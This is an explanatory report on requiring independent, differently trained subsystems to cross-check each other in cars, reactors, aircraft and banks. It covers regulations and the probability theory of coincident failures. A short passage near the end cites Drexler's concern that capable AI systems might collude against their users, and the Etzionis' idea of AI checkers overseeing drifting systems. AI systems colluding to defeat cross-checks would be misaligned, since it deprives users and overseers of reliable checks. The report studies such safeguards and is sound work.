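# Requiring independent subsystems and differently trained models to cross-check each other

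## What a cross-checking requirement asks for

Cross-checking keeps an important decision in an automated system from depending on a single piece of software. Two or more subsystems work on the same task, the system automatically compares their outputs, and a fixed rule determines what happens when the outputs differ. The idea is older than modern AI. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) gives the example of the Space Shuttle, which had four flight-control computers that ran in step and voted out any one that disagreed, plus a fifth, independent computer as a backup. Engineers and some regulators now want something similar for systems that use machine learning, meaning software that learns its behaviour from examples.

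Self-driving cars are the clearest current example. *True Redundancy* describes a design by Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, that starts with two development vehicles, one driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar (laser ranging) alone. Each subsystem has to sense everything that matters on the road and build a complete picture of it, and the production car carries both. Other makers often fit the same sensors but use each one to cover what the others detect poorly, then merge the signals into one picture, so if that picture is wrong, the car has no second one to compare it with.

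A cross-checking requirement asks engineers to build subsystems that check each other and to train the models inside them differently. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system for motorway traffic jams. In its simplified worked example, the camera, radar and lidar subsystems are neural networks, and engineers train each on an independent set of road data to make simultaneous failures less likely. deVadoss and Artzt propose combining both measures for mission-critical AI generally. Several peer models would vote, and they would differ in algorithm, hardware and training data and ideally come from different vendors.

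### Redundancy and diversity

A *channel* is one of several subsystems that perform the same task and whose outputs the system compares. *Redundancy* means having more than one channel for a task, whether or not the channels differ. *Diversity* means deliberately making channels differ in design, data, sensors or developers to keep them from failing together. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) illustrates redundancy with duplicate brakes and diversity with a mix of camera, radar and lidar.

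Redundancy alone protects well against hardware faults, because chips and cables mostly fail at unrelated times. When one copy of a computer dies, the other is usually still running. But an error in a trained model is present in every copy. Suppose a pedestrian detector has learned to overlook people in wheelchairs. A second copy, given the same image, overlooks them too, so comparing the two outputs doesn't reveal the error. Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* starts from this problem and applies to learned models a 1970s remedy for ordinary software, which was to write the same program several times independently.

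Copies of a model can still help if they receive different inputs. Two cameras at different angles may give one model a bad view and a good view of the same object. In Machida's illustrative example, a model errs on 20% of images, and when it errs on one view it errs on the other 40% of the time, so both answers are wrong in 8% of cases. That gain disappears if the inputs are identical. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends using identical AI components and accepting a result only when they agree. This check can expose a broken or tampered unit. CSIRO also presents it as a way to address the model's own uncertainty, which looks optimistic unless the inputs differ or the model picks its outputs partly at random.

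A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more channels are wrong on the same input. Some happen by chance, as when low sun blinds the camera just as a stray reflection confuses the radar. A *common-cause failure* is a coincident failure with a single origin, such as a shared specification, sensor, data set or component. *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov for builders of autonomous vehicles, cites the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems of the same kind as the primary ones failed in the same way. Very different channels can also share a weakness. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so a stopped car is hard for both at once. Failures are *independent* only if an error in one channel doesn't change the chance of an error in the other, which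 is not the case for stopped cars.

### Four arrangements

A cross-checking requirement is incomplete unless it specifies what happens after a disagreement. Under the simplest rule, a comparator checks the outputs of two channels, and the system acts only if they match within some tolerance. Otherwise it enters a safe state, which for a car may mean braking to a halt. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) models a design with this kind of "2-out-of-2" comparison between two independent microcontrollers. The comparator can detect an error but cannot tell which channel made it, so the arrangement suits machines that can stop safely and is little use to an aircraft in flight. The rule also causes problems when the channels are designed differently, because their outputs constantly differ in ways that do not matter, such as by half a metre in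 the position of the car ahead. *The Safety Shell* (2023) gives this as the main drawback of one earlier vehicle design, because insignificant differences between its perception systems could keep stopping the car. Widening the tolerance reduces the number of stops but lets more real errors through.

With three channels, the system can take a majority vote. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the camera, radar and lidar channels each track objects, calculate whether the car is too close to one for its speed, and if so request emergency braking. The car brakes when at least two channels request it, so a single channel cannot prevent braking by missing a stopped vehicle or cause it by reporting a vehicle that isn't there.

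A majority vote overrules a lone dissenting channel even when that channel is right. deVadoss and Artzt describe a car that drives on because four of its five modules classify an object as a plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person. In their example the four are correct, but the vote alone does not establish that. They also call for four modules rather than three to tolerate one faulty module, because it might send different answers to different peers. (Three are enough if every module reports to a single trusted voter.) Voting can settle whether to brake, but three different estimates of how the lane curves have no majority, as Mobileye pointed out in late 2024.

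A main channel with a *checker* avoids this problem, because the checker only has to check whether the main channel's output is acceptable. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that uses its own lidar and triggers emergency braking if the network's action would lead to a crash. Because the monitor does not need to be able to drive, it can be much simpler than the network, and engineers can verify it far more thoroughly. In Mobileye's version for lane geometry, a primary system proposes where the lane runs and a guardian checks whether that proposal is valid. If it is not, the car follows the proposal of a fallback system. A wrong result then requires two failures, for instance a wrong proposal from the primary and a guardian that accepts it. Mobileye states that if each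 of the three parts fails independently with probability at most ε, the combined error is of the order of ε². For parts that each fail 1% of the time, that comes to about 0.03%, the same as for a majority vote of three.

Designers sometimes use one channel to check another because they have no third channel to break a tie. Bloomfield and colleagues studied a converted golf cart that measured distance with both lidar and a stereo camera. Its designers trusted the lidar more and used the camera's measurement to check it.

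In the remaining arrangement, both channels process every case, and the system acts where they agree and sends disagreements to a person. This requires time for review, so it suits loan decisions but not emergency braking. It also requires a tolerable *disagreement rate*, the share of inputs on which the two channels give different outputs. If two channels are each independently wrong on 1% of yes-or-no cases, 1,980 out of 100,000 cases go to the reviewer. The reviewer doesn't see the roughly 10 cases in which both channels are wrong, because the channels agree on them.

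Actual designs mix these arrangements. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a framework for automated vehicles, uses a voter across several AI perception models and adds a separate non-AI path as a fallback.

### Misses and false alarms

A channel can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm, and the rule for combining channels determines which error the system is more prone to. Suppose two alarms each miss 1% of hazards and each go off in 1% of harmless situations, with independent errors. If the system acts when either alarm sounds, it misses a hazard only when both alarms miss it, which happens for 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of hazards. It raises a false alarm when at least one alarm goes off in a harmless situation, which happens in 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of those situations. If the system acts only when both alarms sound, it misses 1.99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.01% of harmless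 situations. Real traffic contains far more harmless situations than hazards, so the last two columns of the table apply these percentages to 1,000 hazards and a million harmless situations.

| Rule | Hazards missed | False alarms | Missed, of 1,000 hazards | False alarms, in 1,000,000 harmless situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm alone | 1% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Act if either sounds | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.1 | 19,900 |
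| Act only if both sound | 1.99% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 |
| Act if two of three sound | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.3 | 298 |

A third alarm lets the system reduce both misses and false alarms at once. With only two, the miss rate can differ by a factor of about 200 depending on how the builder combines them, and a rule that independent systems shall check each other doesn't specify the combination. A car that stops whenever its two channels disagree has the same error rates as one that acts on either alarm. False alarms can also cause collisions. Terrosi and colleagues mention that hard braking often gets test vehicles hit from behind. The two errors therefore need separate accounts. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from Mobileye, treats dangerous misses and dangerous "ghosts" (objects that are not there) separately, and assumes approximate independence between subsystems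 for each.

### What can differ between learned models

A requirement for "differently trained" models also has to specify the difference. Builders have at least these choices:

- The training data. Teams can collect separate sets, or merely split one set into parts.
- The sensors and other inputs, from two camera angles to entirely different physical principles.
- The architecture or algorithm. Within its camera subsystem Mobileye detects vehicles both by recognising patterns in a single image and by triangulating between several cameras.
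- The training method, which includes the objective that training optimises, the random starting values and the software tools.
- The developer. Machida counts different developers and programming languages among the sources of difference, and Bloomfield and colleagues add that the team that tests a model should be independent of the team that builds it.

These options differ greatly in cost, and probably in effect. Two models trained on separate halves of one data set have different training data, but if the set contains no overturned lorries, both models will encounter their first one on the road. deVadoss and Artzt count even this mild variation (subsets of the data, or new starting values) as diversity, and describe the resulting models as making independent errors. Bloomfield and colleagues advise builders not to assume independence and to measure, where they can, how far the failures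 coincide.

Whether a model changes after deployment also matters. A *frozen model* keeps the same parameters after approval or deployment, while a *self-learning model* continues to change as it processes data in operation. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* describes an experimental MD-11 airliner in which a neural network turned ordinary control inputs into differences in engine thrust. Its engineers had trained the network beforehand, and it continued to adapt during flight. A carmaker that retrains its model on fleet data and sends out updates falls between the two, because it deploys a series of frozen models. Any finding about how a self-learning channel differs from its partner applies only at the time of the test.

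### Fewer failures, and evidence of fewer failures

A supervisor, whether a regulator, a certifier or a company's own safety board, wants a system that fails less often. It also wants *assurance*, meaning confidence, based on evidence it can examine, that the system fails rarely enough. Separate channels are appealing largely because they promise to make assurance easier to get. Mobileye claims it can validate each of its subsystems with tens of thousands of hours of data, while a car that merges its sensor data early would need hundreds of millions of hours.

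*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers two independent sensing subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10,000 times one in 10,000, so the pair fails once in 100 million hours, well beyond a target of 10 million. Werling and colleagues give an illustrative example in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. A two-out-of-three vote then has an estimated failure probability of 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

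Both calculations use multiplication, which assumes that failures are independent. Suppose that one in every hundred failures of the camera subsystem coincides with a failure of the radar-lidar subsystem, because conditions such as heavy spray cause both to fail. The pair now fails once in a million hours. That is still a hundred times better than either subsystem alone, but a hundred times worse than the claimed 100 million hours, so the car misses its target. Testing the subsystems separately would probably not reveal this, since 50,000 hours on each would produce about five failures apiece, most likely with no overlap.

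Changing one channel can also make a system's failures differ from what the existing evidence suggests. In simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, further training could make the driving network safer by itself but the whole vehicle less safe. They explain that the hazards the improved network still causes may be the kinds its monitor handles badly. A supervisor with good evidence about the old network and the monitor would have learned little about the new pair. In the camera and radar-lidar example, even one coincident failure would take about a million hours of joint testing to appear, and validating the subsystems separately was attractive because it avoided tests on that scale.

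## What existing rules and proposals say

Few existing rules require channels to differ from one another. The clearest one comes from nuclear power and dates from 1993, when computers were beginning to replace the analogue equipment that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Shutdown systems already had several channels, but if they all ran the same software, one error in it could disable every channel when they were needed.

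### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy has four points. First, a licence applicant must assess the diversity and layers of defence in its design and show that it has dealt with common-cause failures. Second, it must take each event in the plant's accident analysis, such as a burst pipe, and work out what would happen if a shared software failure occurred at the same time. Third, if that failure would disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a different means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. Fourth, the control room must have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the same computers.

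The applicant must therefore always do the analysis, but needs a diverse channel only where the analysis finds a gap. That channel is a backup, and the two systems' outputs are not compared. Either system can shut down the reactor alone, which is the "act if either sounds" rule. This rule suits a reactor because an unnecessary shutdown does far less harm than a missed one.

In NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), the agency's staff asked the commissioners to relax the policy by letting applicants use "risk-informed" arguments, which weigh how much a failure would add to the plant's overall accident risk. Some applicants could then leave out the diverse automatic backup, for instance by showing that other equipment would keep the added risk small even if the software failed in every channel at once. The commissioners approved the request with edits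 on 25 May 2023, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2022 Commission Papers*. The agency updated its reviewers' guidance in NRC's *Final Revision to Standard Review Plan Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). The policy covers new and amended licences for all types of nuclear plant. It concerns digital systems in general and has no provision on how to train a model.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned a study of how well the principles that guide its inspectors fit machine learning. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) describes how these principles rest the case for safety software on "two legs". The first is production excellence, which is evidence that the developer designed, built and tested the software well. The second is independent confidence-building, in which a separate team checks the finished product, preferably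 by different methods. The two legs provide diverse evidence, but both can assess a single system with no second one to cross-check it.

The study found the principles sound but the purpose of each leg unclear. Each leg might be meant to fully demonstrate that the software is fit for use, or the second might only test the weaknesses of the first, in which case it adds less confidence. Machine learning also makes the second leg hard to carry out. A model that takes camera images as input has too many possible inputs to check completely. Part of its specification is also implicit in the training data, so a checker has no full written version to compare the model against.

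ONR's study gives examples of small changes to an image that make a classifier answer wrongly. It concludes that learned models need safeguards, layers of defence and diversity around them, because on their own they may not be as reliable as conventional digital devices. It also cautions that diversity in software development raises reliability on average, but that the gain in a particular system "needs specific evaluation". The average gain gives a regulator reason to recommend diversity across an industry, but does not justify crediting one plant with a particular improvement. The study is non-binding advice and mostly assumes frozen models. It notes that a model that learns in operation needs extra assurance because its behaviour could become unsafe over time.

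### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The requirements fall mainly on providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name. *Article 15* of the Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lives and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the systems themselves or their surroundings.

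Article 15 permits but does not require providers to use redundancy to achieve robustness. Redundancy may include backup or fail-safe plans. Providers that choose it may use identical channels, since the article does not mention differences in design or training data. Cars and aircraft, where redundant channels are most familiar, fall under separate EU product laws, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

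No provider has to comply yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that it moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. The new date for high-risk AI embedded in products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the Commission to add the high-risk requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

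In its guidance on meeting the robustness duties, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, treats redundancy mainly as a way to keep a service running. It asks providers to copy data and models automatically, have tools for recovering from failures, and maintain a second location such as secure cloud hosting. Its worked example is a system that helps police stations identify false crime reports. The provider runs it in data centres at several sites so that an outage at one does not stop the service, but if the model classifies a true report as false, it does so at every site.

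Elsewhere in the guidance, AESIA suggests considering ensembles, which combine several models, as a design measure to make a system more robust, including against deliberate attack. It also notes that two valid models can rely most on different inputs, so any procedure for comparing them needs a way to settle discrepancies, such as a vote. But neither point is in the chapter on redundancy, which a provider could follow closely without training a second model.

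Article 15 sets a firmer rule for models that keep learning after they go on the market. Their providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a lending model that learns from repayment records has no data on how the people it rejected would have repaid, so an early bias against one group can persist. The duty is formally binding, but it addresses a system's effect on its own inputs and does not require two self-learning channels to be kept different from each other. AESIA advises applying the same measures to systems that a provider retrains and updates, which would include the carmaker that releases a series of frozen models.

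### Technical standards and aviation guidance

Engineers in many industries work to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. Other standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, adapt it to particular sectors. These standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract adopts them. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a function that runs continuously should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a higher level typically involves more redundancy, more rigorous testing, and stricter limits on design and operation.

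IEC 61508 lists software techniques and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each safety integrity level. The 2010 edition includes separately developed channels, and recommends them more strongly when they are built to different specifications than when they share one. This makes sense because two teams that correctly implement the same mistaken specification will produce the same error. The 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

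The standard deals mainly with faults, meaning departures from the designer's intent. A pedestrian detector that never learned to recognise wheelchairs may have no fault in this sense, since every component works as designed. The National Academies describe a separate road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, as covering systems that work as intended but meet situations they can't handle.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers the use of AI in safety functions. It discusses measures that designers can choose, including redundancy, ensembles, diversity, and conventional software that keeps an AI component within safe limits. It is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. The standards bodies have been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which includes a part on requirements.

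European certification rules for large aeroplanes do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. This binding requirement pushes manufacturers towards separate channels for critical functions but leaves the design to them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist a crew member or work alongside one, and its learning-assurance method applies to models that the developer freezes before approval. Where a developer cannot fully explain or verify a model, EASA looks for further mitigation, such as monitoring the output and handing over to a backup. The paper is guidance, and EASA began consulting on formal specifications in late 2025.

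### Bank supervision

Banks have long compared their models with alternatives. From 2011 to 2026, the main US guidance was a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. It described "benchmarking", in which a bank compares a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models and investigates any discrepancy. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the letter with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

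The new text keeps benchmarking as an option. The regulators suggest that when a bank validating a model finds it impractical to evaluate the underlying theory, comparing the model with others may be more practical. Machine learning models fit this description well. The guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

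Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Benchmarking also differs from a cross-check, because a bank can compare two models on a sample of past loans, approve one, and then let it decide every new application alone. The comparison may show that the chosen model assesses self-employed applicants poorly, but no second model will check its decisions when they apply.

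The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess each model's own risk and the combined risk of all their models, including risk from reliance on common data, assumptions or methods. For example, if a bank trains a main model and a challenger model on loans from a decade of low interest rates, both may underestimate defaults when rates rise, and their agreement would give the bank false reassurance.

### Who asks for different training data

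None of the binding rules covered here requires channels to have different training data. Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality standards for the data behind high-risk systems, requiring it to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Two models trained on the same good data set could both comply. The closest thing to a requirement for different data is a recommendation from Bloomfield and colleagues that builders of autonomous vehicles use diverse training sets.

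| Text | Position on separate or different channels | Force in late 2026 | Different training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy | Analysis of shared failures; a diverse backup or an accepted risk argument where they matter | Required for licensing | No provision |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Redundancy is one way to be robust | Permitted; the robustness duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No provision |
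| IEC 61508 | Diverse software is one graded technique | Recommended; binding only where adopted | No provision |
| EASA concept paper | Monitoring and backup where other evidence falls short | Recommended | Not required |
| UK nuclear study | Diversity and layers of defence around learned models | Advice to the regulator | Not required |
| US bank guidance | Comparison with other models is one way to validate | Suggested; not enforceable | Common data counts as a risk |
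| Bloomfield and colleagues | Diversity throughout development | Recommended | Recommended |

### Proposals that go further

The guidance by Bloomfield and colleagues draws on TIGARS, a project on gaps in the assurance of autonomous road vehicles. They advise developers and operators to review their layers of defence and adopt an explicit diversity strategy. The strategy should weigh the benefits of diversity against the added complexity and openings for attackers. They suggest varying the development platform, the model architecture and the sensor manufacturer as well as the training data.

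They also suggest dividing the operating conditions among models, and tried this on a small radio-controlled car. One model classified each image as a straight or a corner, then passed the steering to a specialist model for that case. In early offline tests this did significantly better than a single model, although the first model sometimes chose the wrong specialist. Because only one specialist processes each image, this design divides the work but has no second channel to catch a wrong steering angle.

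It is still unclear how different training sets should be. Bloomfield and colleagues cite 1990s research on character recognition, which found that carefully planned training can make models more diverse but, they note, offered very little practical advice. The same research showed that it matters whether channels give the same wrong answer. A comparator detects a problem if one model reads a handwritten 7 as a 1 and another reads it as a 9, but not if both read it as a 1. According to the guidance, gains from diversity are usually well below what independence would give. A rule that copied the guidance's list of options but not its advice to measure coincident failures would leave out the check on whether those options worked.

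In *Designing AI Systems That Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni argued that AI systems that keep learning can drift from their designers' intentions. They proposed that separate AI programs, called checkers in this report, help people keep such systems within the law and agreed values. A checker might audit a lending model for discrimination or monitor whether a self-driving car has learned to speed. A regulator that adopted the idea would still have to decide how the checker should differ from the system it oversees, because a checker trained on the same past decisions as a biased lending model could learn the same bias and fail to flag it.

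In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a technology researcher then at Oxford, argued more broadly that very capable AI could take the form of many specialised systems. He said people could use systems with different training and tasks to assess one another's work. He was partly concerned that capable systems might collude against their users, which should be harder if the systems differ and their communication is limited. Collusion is a different problem from systems accidentally failing at the same time, so data on how often two road-object detectors miss the same lorry would be of little use in assessing the risk of it.

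### Prescribing a design or a result

A regulator could require a particular design, such as cross-checking, or require a result, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and let builders decide whether a second channel is the best way to achieve it. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, would allow both approaches. It proposes a US federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before they go on sale. The agency would classify algorithms by how risky and hard to predict they are, and could set standards for their design and performance. It could also keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their developers show they are safe.

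Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, doubts that one agency or one rule could regulate machine learning. Algorithms differ in type, data and use, and they change over time. Expertise in overseeing share trading helps little with medical devices, so he would leave oversight mostly to existing specialist regulators. He also rejects a uniform design standard because it would require regulators to tell firms exactly how to design, train and use their algorithms, and regulators will almost never know enough to do that.

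His objection applies strongly to a general rule that every important decision needs two differently trained models. In a system that sorts job applications, a second model trained on another firm's hiring records might simply add that firm's prejudices. The objection applies much less to a rule about one known defect in one product, such as the US order requiring the Boeing 737 MAX's software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one.

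Prescribing results is also difficult. Coglianese accepts that it can work when machine learning is part of a larger system that a regulator can test and monitor. Otherwise the regulator needs a clear, measurable outcome, and even for safety he asks, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" Defenders of design rules can add that even a clear target may be too demanding to measure. In the car example above, the target was one failure in 10 million hours. A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 1,000 days to drive that many hours, and a system that only just met the target would fail about once in that time. The maker would probably have changed the software well before then. If failures are too rare to count, the regulator can examine little except the design and the evidence behind it.

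This is a good argument for inspecting designs, but a weaker one for prescribing them. An inspector can confirm that a car has two channels and that engineers trained them on different data, but neither fact shows how often both channels fail together. A builder could also technically satisfy such a rule easily by splitting one data set in half, and the inspector would have no measured result to support an objection.

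Coglianese favours management-based regulation where neither kind of rule fits. The regulator requires a firm to look for its own risks, plan how to control them, train its staff and keep records, sometimes with an outside audit. Regulators already use this approach for food safety and chemical plant security. For cross-checking, such a rule could require a firm to explain how its channels differ, test them on the same inputs, and report how often they are wrong together. The firm could choose its own design but would have to produce evidence that it would not need under a rule that only required two models.

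The main risk, which Coglianese acknowledges, is that firms come to treat the exercise as paperwork. The US nuclear policy is similar in that it requires an analysis of shared failures before a plant's equipment requirements are set. Under that policy, specialist staff review each application in a single industry. A regulator responsible for thousands of lending, hiring and medical models would receive far more analyses than it could examine that closely.

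## What probability theory shows

The most direct evidence that shared failures are rare is a long run of tests without one. Probability theory gives the number of tests needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below a given level.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a channel fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent and resemble real use. The chance that it gets through N trials without failing is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p. If N is 3/p, that chance is about e^(−3), or 5%. A channel that fails with probability p or higher would therefore pass 3/p trials without a failure at most about one time in 20, so statisticians say that passing them all gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p.

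For 99% confidence, the number rises to 4.6/p. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) applies this to nuclear shutdown systems. To be 99% confident that such a system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs it), testers must see it handle about 46,000 demands without failing. Testers completed such a test on the shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British power station.

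These figures are for the best case. A single failure during the run raises the requirement for 95% confidence from 3/p to about 4.7/p trials. A channel that only just meets its target has a 5% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure, so to be likely to pass, a channel must be several times better than the claim. If the builder changes the software, Littlewood and colleagues consider it conservative to restart the count, because a bad fix can add a new fault.

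Now take a target of one failure in 100 million trials. A single channel needs 300 million trials without a failure. Suppose instead that the system has two channels and fails only when both do. If their failures are independent, a rate of one in 10,000 for each is enough, as in the earlier example of two sensing subsystems. Showing this takes 30,000 trials per channel, or 60,000 in all, which is 5,000 times fewer. (A tester who wants 95% confidence in both results together should run about 37,000 on each.)

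Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how large this saving could be for self-driving cars. They started from German road deaths in 2019 and required the car to be ten times safer than a human driver. Under their most favourable assumptions, testing its vision as a single system would take 1.5 trillion camera frames. Labelling them by hand would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Two independent subsystems would reduce the number to 52 million frames, and three would reduce it to 1.5 million, which an ambitious company could label.

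### Why separate development does not make failures independent

Early advocates of having several teams write the same program used "independent" mainly to mean that the teams did not talk to each other. Littlewood and colleagues note that people then tended to assume that the programs would also fail independently. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that this does not follow, even if the teams are perfectly separated.

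Their model starts with all the versions of a program that teams might write for a given task, some more likely than others. Developing a version amounts to drawing one at random from this population. For neural networks, the population would be all the networks that one training procedure could produce from different samples of data and different random starting values. The difficulty of an input x is θ(x), the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on x. A clear view of an empty road might have a θ close to zero, while a pedestrian half hidden behind a van in heavy rain might have a θ of 0.3.

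Draw two versions separately and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), and nothing connects the draws, so both fail with probability θ(x)². For that one input, multiplying is correct. But nobody knows which input a system will meet next, so its failure rate is an average over all inputs, with common inputs counting for more. Write E for that average. One version fails with probability E[θ] and a pair fails together with probability E[θ²]. By the definition of variance,

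E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Independence would give E[θ]² alone. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, and pointed out that anyone who multiplies failure rates implicitly assumes it.

For example, suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and a version fails on each of these with probability θ = 0.1. The other 90% never cause a failure. One version then fails on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is ten times the 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, that independence would predict. The pair still fails together only a tenth as often as one version fails alone.

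The two versions in this example share no code, data or developers, but their failures are correlated because both fail only on hard inputs. Version B's overall chance of failing is 1%. If version A has failed, the input must be a hard one, and B's chance of failing on it is 10%. Keeping teams apart can stop them from copying each other's mistakes, but it doesn't reduce this correlation.

The effect can be large even when each version rarely fails. If all inputs had θ = 0.01, one version would fail 1% of the time and a pair 0.01%. If instead every possible version failed on the same 1% of inputs and no others, one version would still fail 1% of the time, but so would a pair, and the second version would add nothing. Testing either version alone would give the same failure rate in both cases.

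Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how several versions would perform under a majority vote. They had no data on difficulty, so they assumed a pattern they considered reasonable, in which no version failed on about 99% of inputs and one version in ten failed on the hardest inputs. Under this assumption, a single version would fail twice in 10,000 trials. A majority vote of five versions would fail about 100 times less often, compared with more than 100,000 times less often if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

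For some inputs, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority vote of five 68% of the time. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which most versions fail. Most models might fail on an overturned lorry, for example, if few of them had seen one in training.

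### When the channels come from different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the processes to differ, for instance in programming language or testing method. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA(x) or θB(x). A version from method A and a version from method B fail together with probability

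E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When the two methods are the same, the covariance equals the variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's result again.

With trained models, the choice of training data is part of the method, so the formula gives a rule about "different data" a precise meaning. Different data reduce coincident failures only to the extent that they make different inputs hard for each model. If a team trains two models on random halves of one data set, the same inputs are hard for both, so under this formula the team has used one method twice. Training one model on data from a desert city and the other on data from a snowy city could reduce coincident failures more, because the first would perform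 poorly in snow and the second in dust. Both would still perform poorly on anything rare in both cities.

In the worked example, each method has a hard region that covers 10% of inputs. The probability of failure, θ, is 0.1 inside that region and zero outside it. Each channel alone therefore fails on 1% of inputs, and the pair's failure rate depends on how much the two hard regions overlap.

| Overlap of the hard regions | Inputs hard for both | Pair fails on | Compared with independence |
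|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide | 10% | 0.1% | 10 times as often |
| Half of each lies inside the other | 5% | 0.05% | 5 times as often |
| They overlap by chance | 1% | 0.01% | The same |
| They do not overlap | None | 0% | Better |

Two models fail together as rarely as independent ones only if nine-tenths of the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Even then, a small set of inputs that are very hard for both can cancel the gain. Suppose the hard regions overlap by chance, but 90% of models from either method also fail on a further 0.1% of inputs, perhaps those with dense fog. Each channel's own failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.09%, but the rate at which both fail together rises from 0.01% to about 0.09%, almost as high as if the two hard regions had coincided.

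The last row of the table, where a pair is safer than independence predicts, is mathematically possible, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it for a real system. They also warned against assuming independence when channels use different physical measurements, because the same situation can be hard to interpret from either set of readings. For example, both radar and lidar readings of a stopped car can be hard to interpret.

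A very different method can also be a bad choice if it is worse. Suppose method B produces models that fail on 15% of the inputs that are hard for method A, and on many other inputs. One model from each method would fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.15%, of inputs, compared with 0.1% for two models from method A. This could easily happen to a builder who has one large, good data set and has to find another.

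When three models vote, more diversity can make the system less reliable than a single model. Suppose models A, B and C each fail on 1% of inputs, always in pairs. A and B fail together on 0.5% of inputs, B and C on another 0.5%, and A and C on another 0.5%. If the answers are yes or no, the two wrong answers outvote the right one each time, so the vote is wrong on 1.5% of inputs. Three identical copies of one model would be wrong on only 1%. Real models are unlikely to fail in exactly this pattern, but Littlewood and colleagues mention that such cases exist, so no general theorem can show that diversity improves voting.

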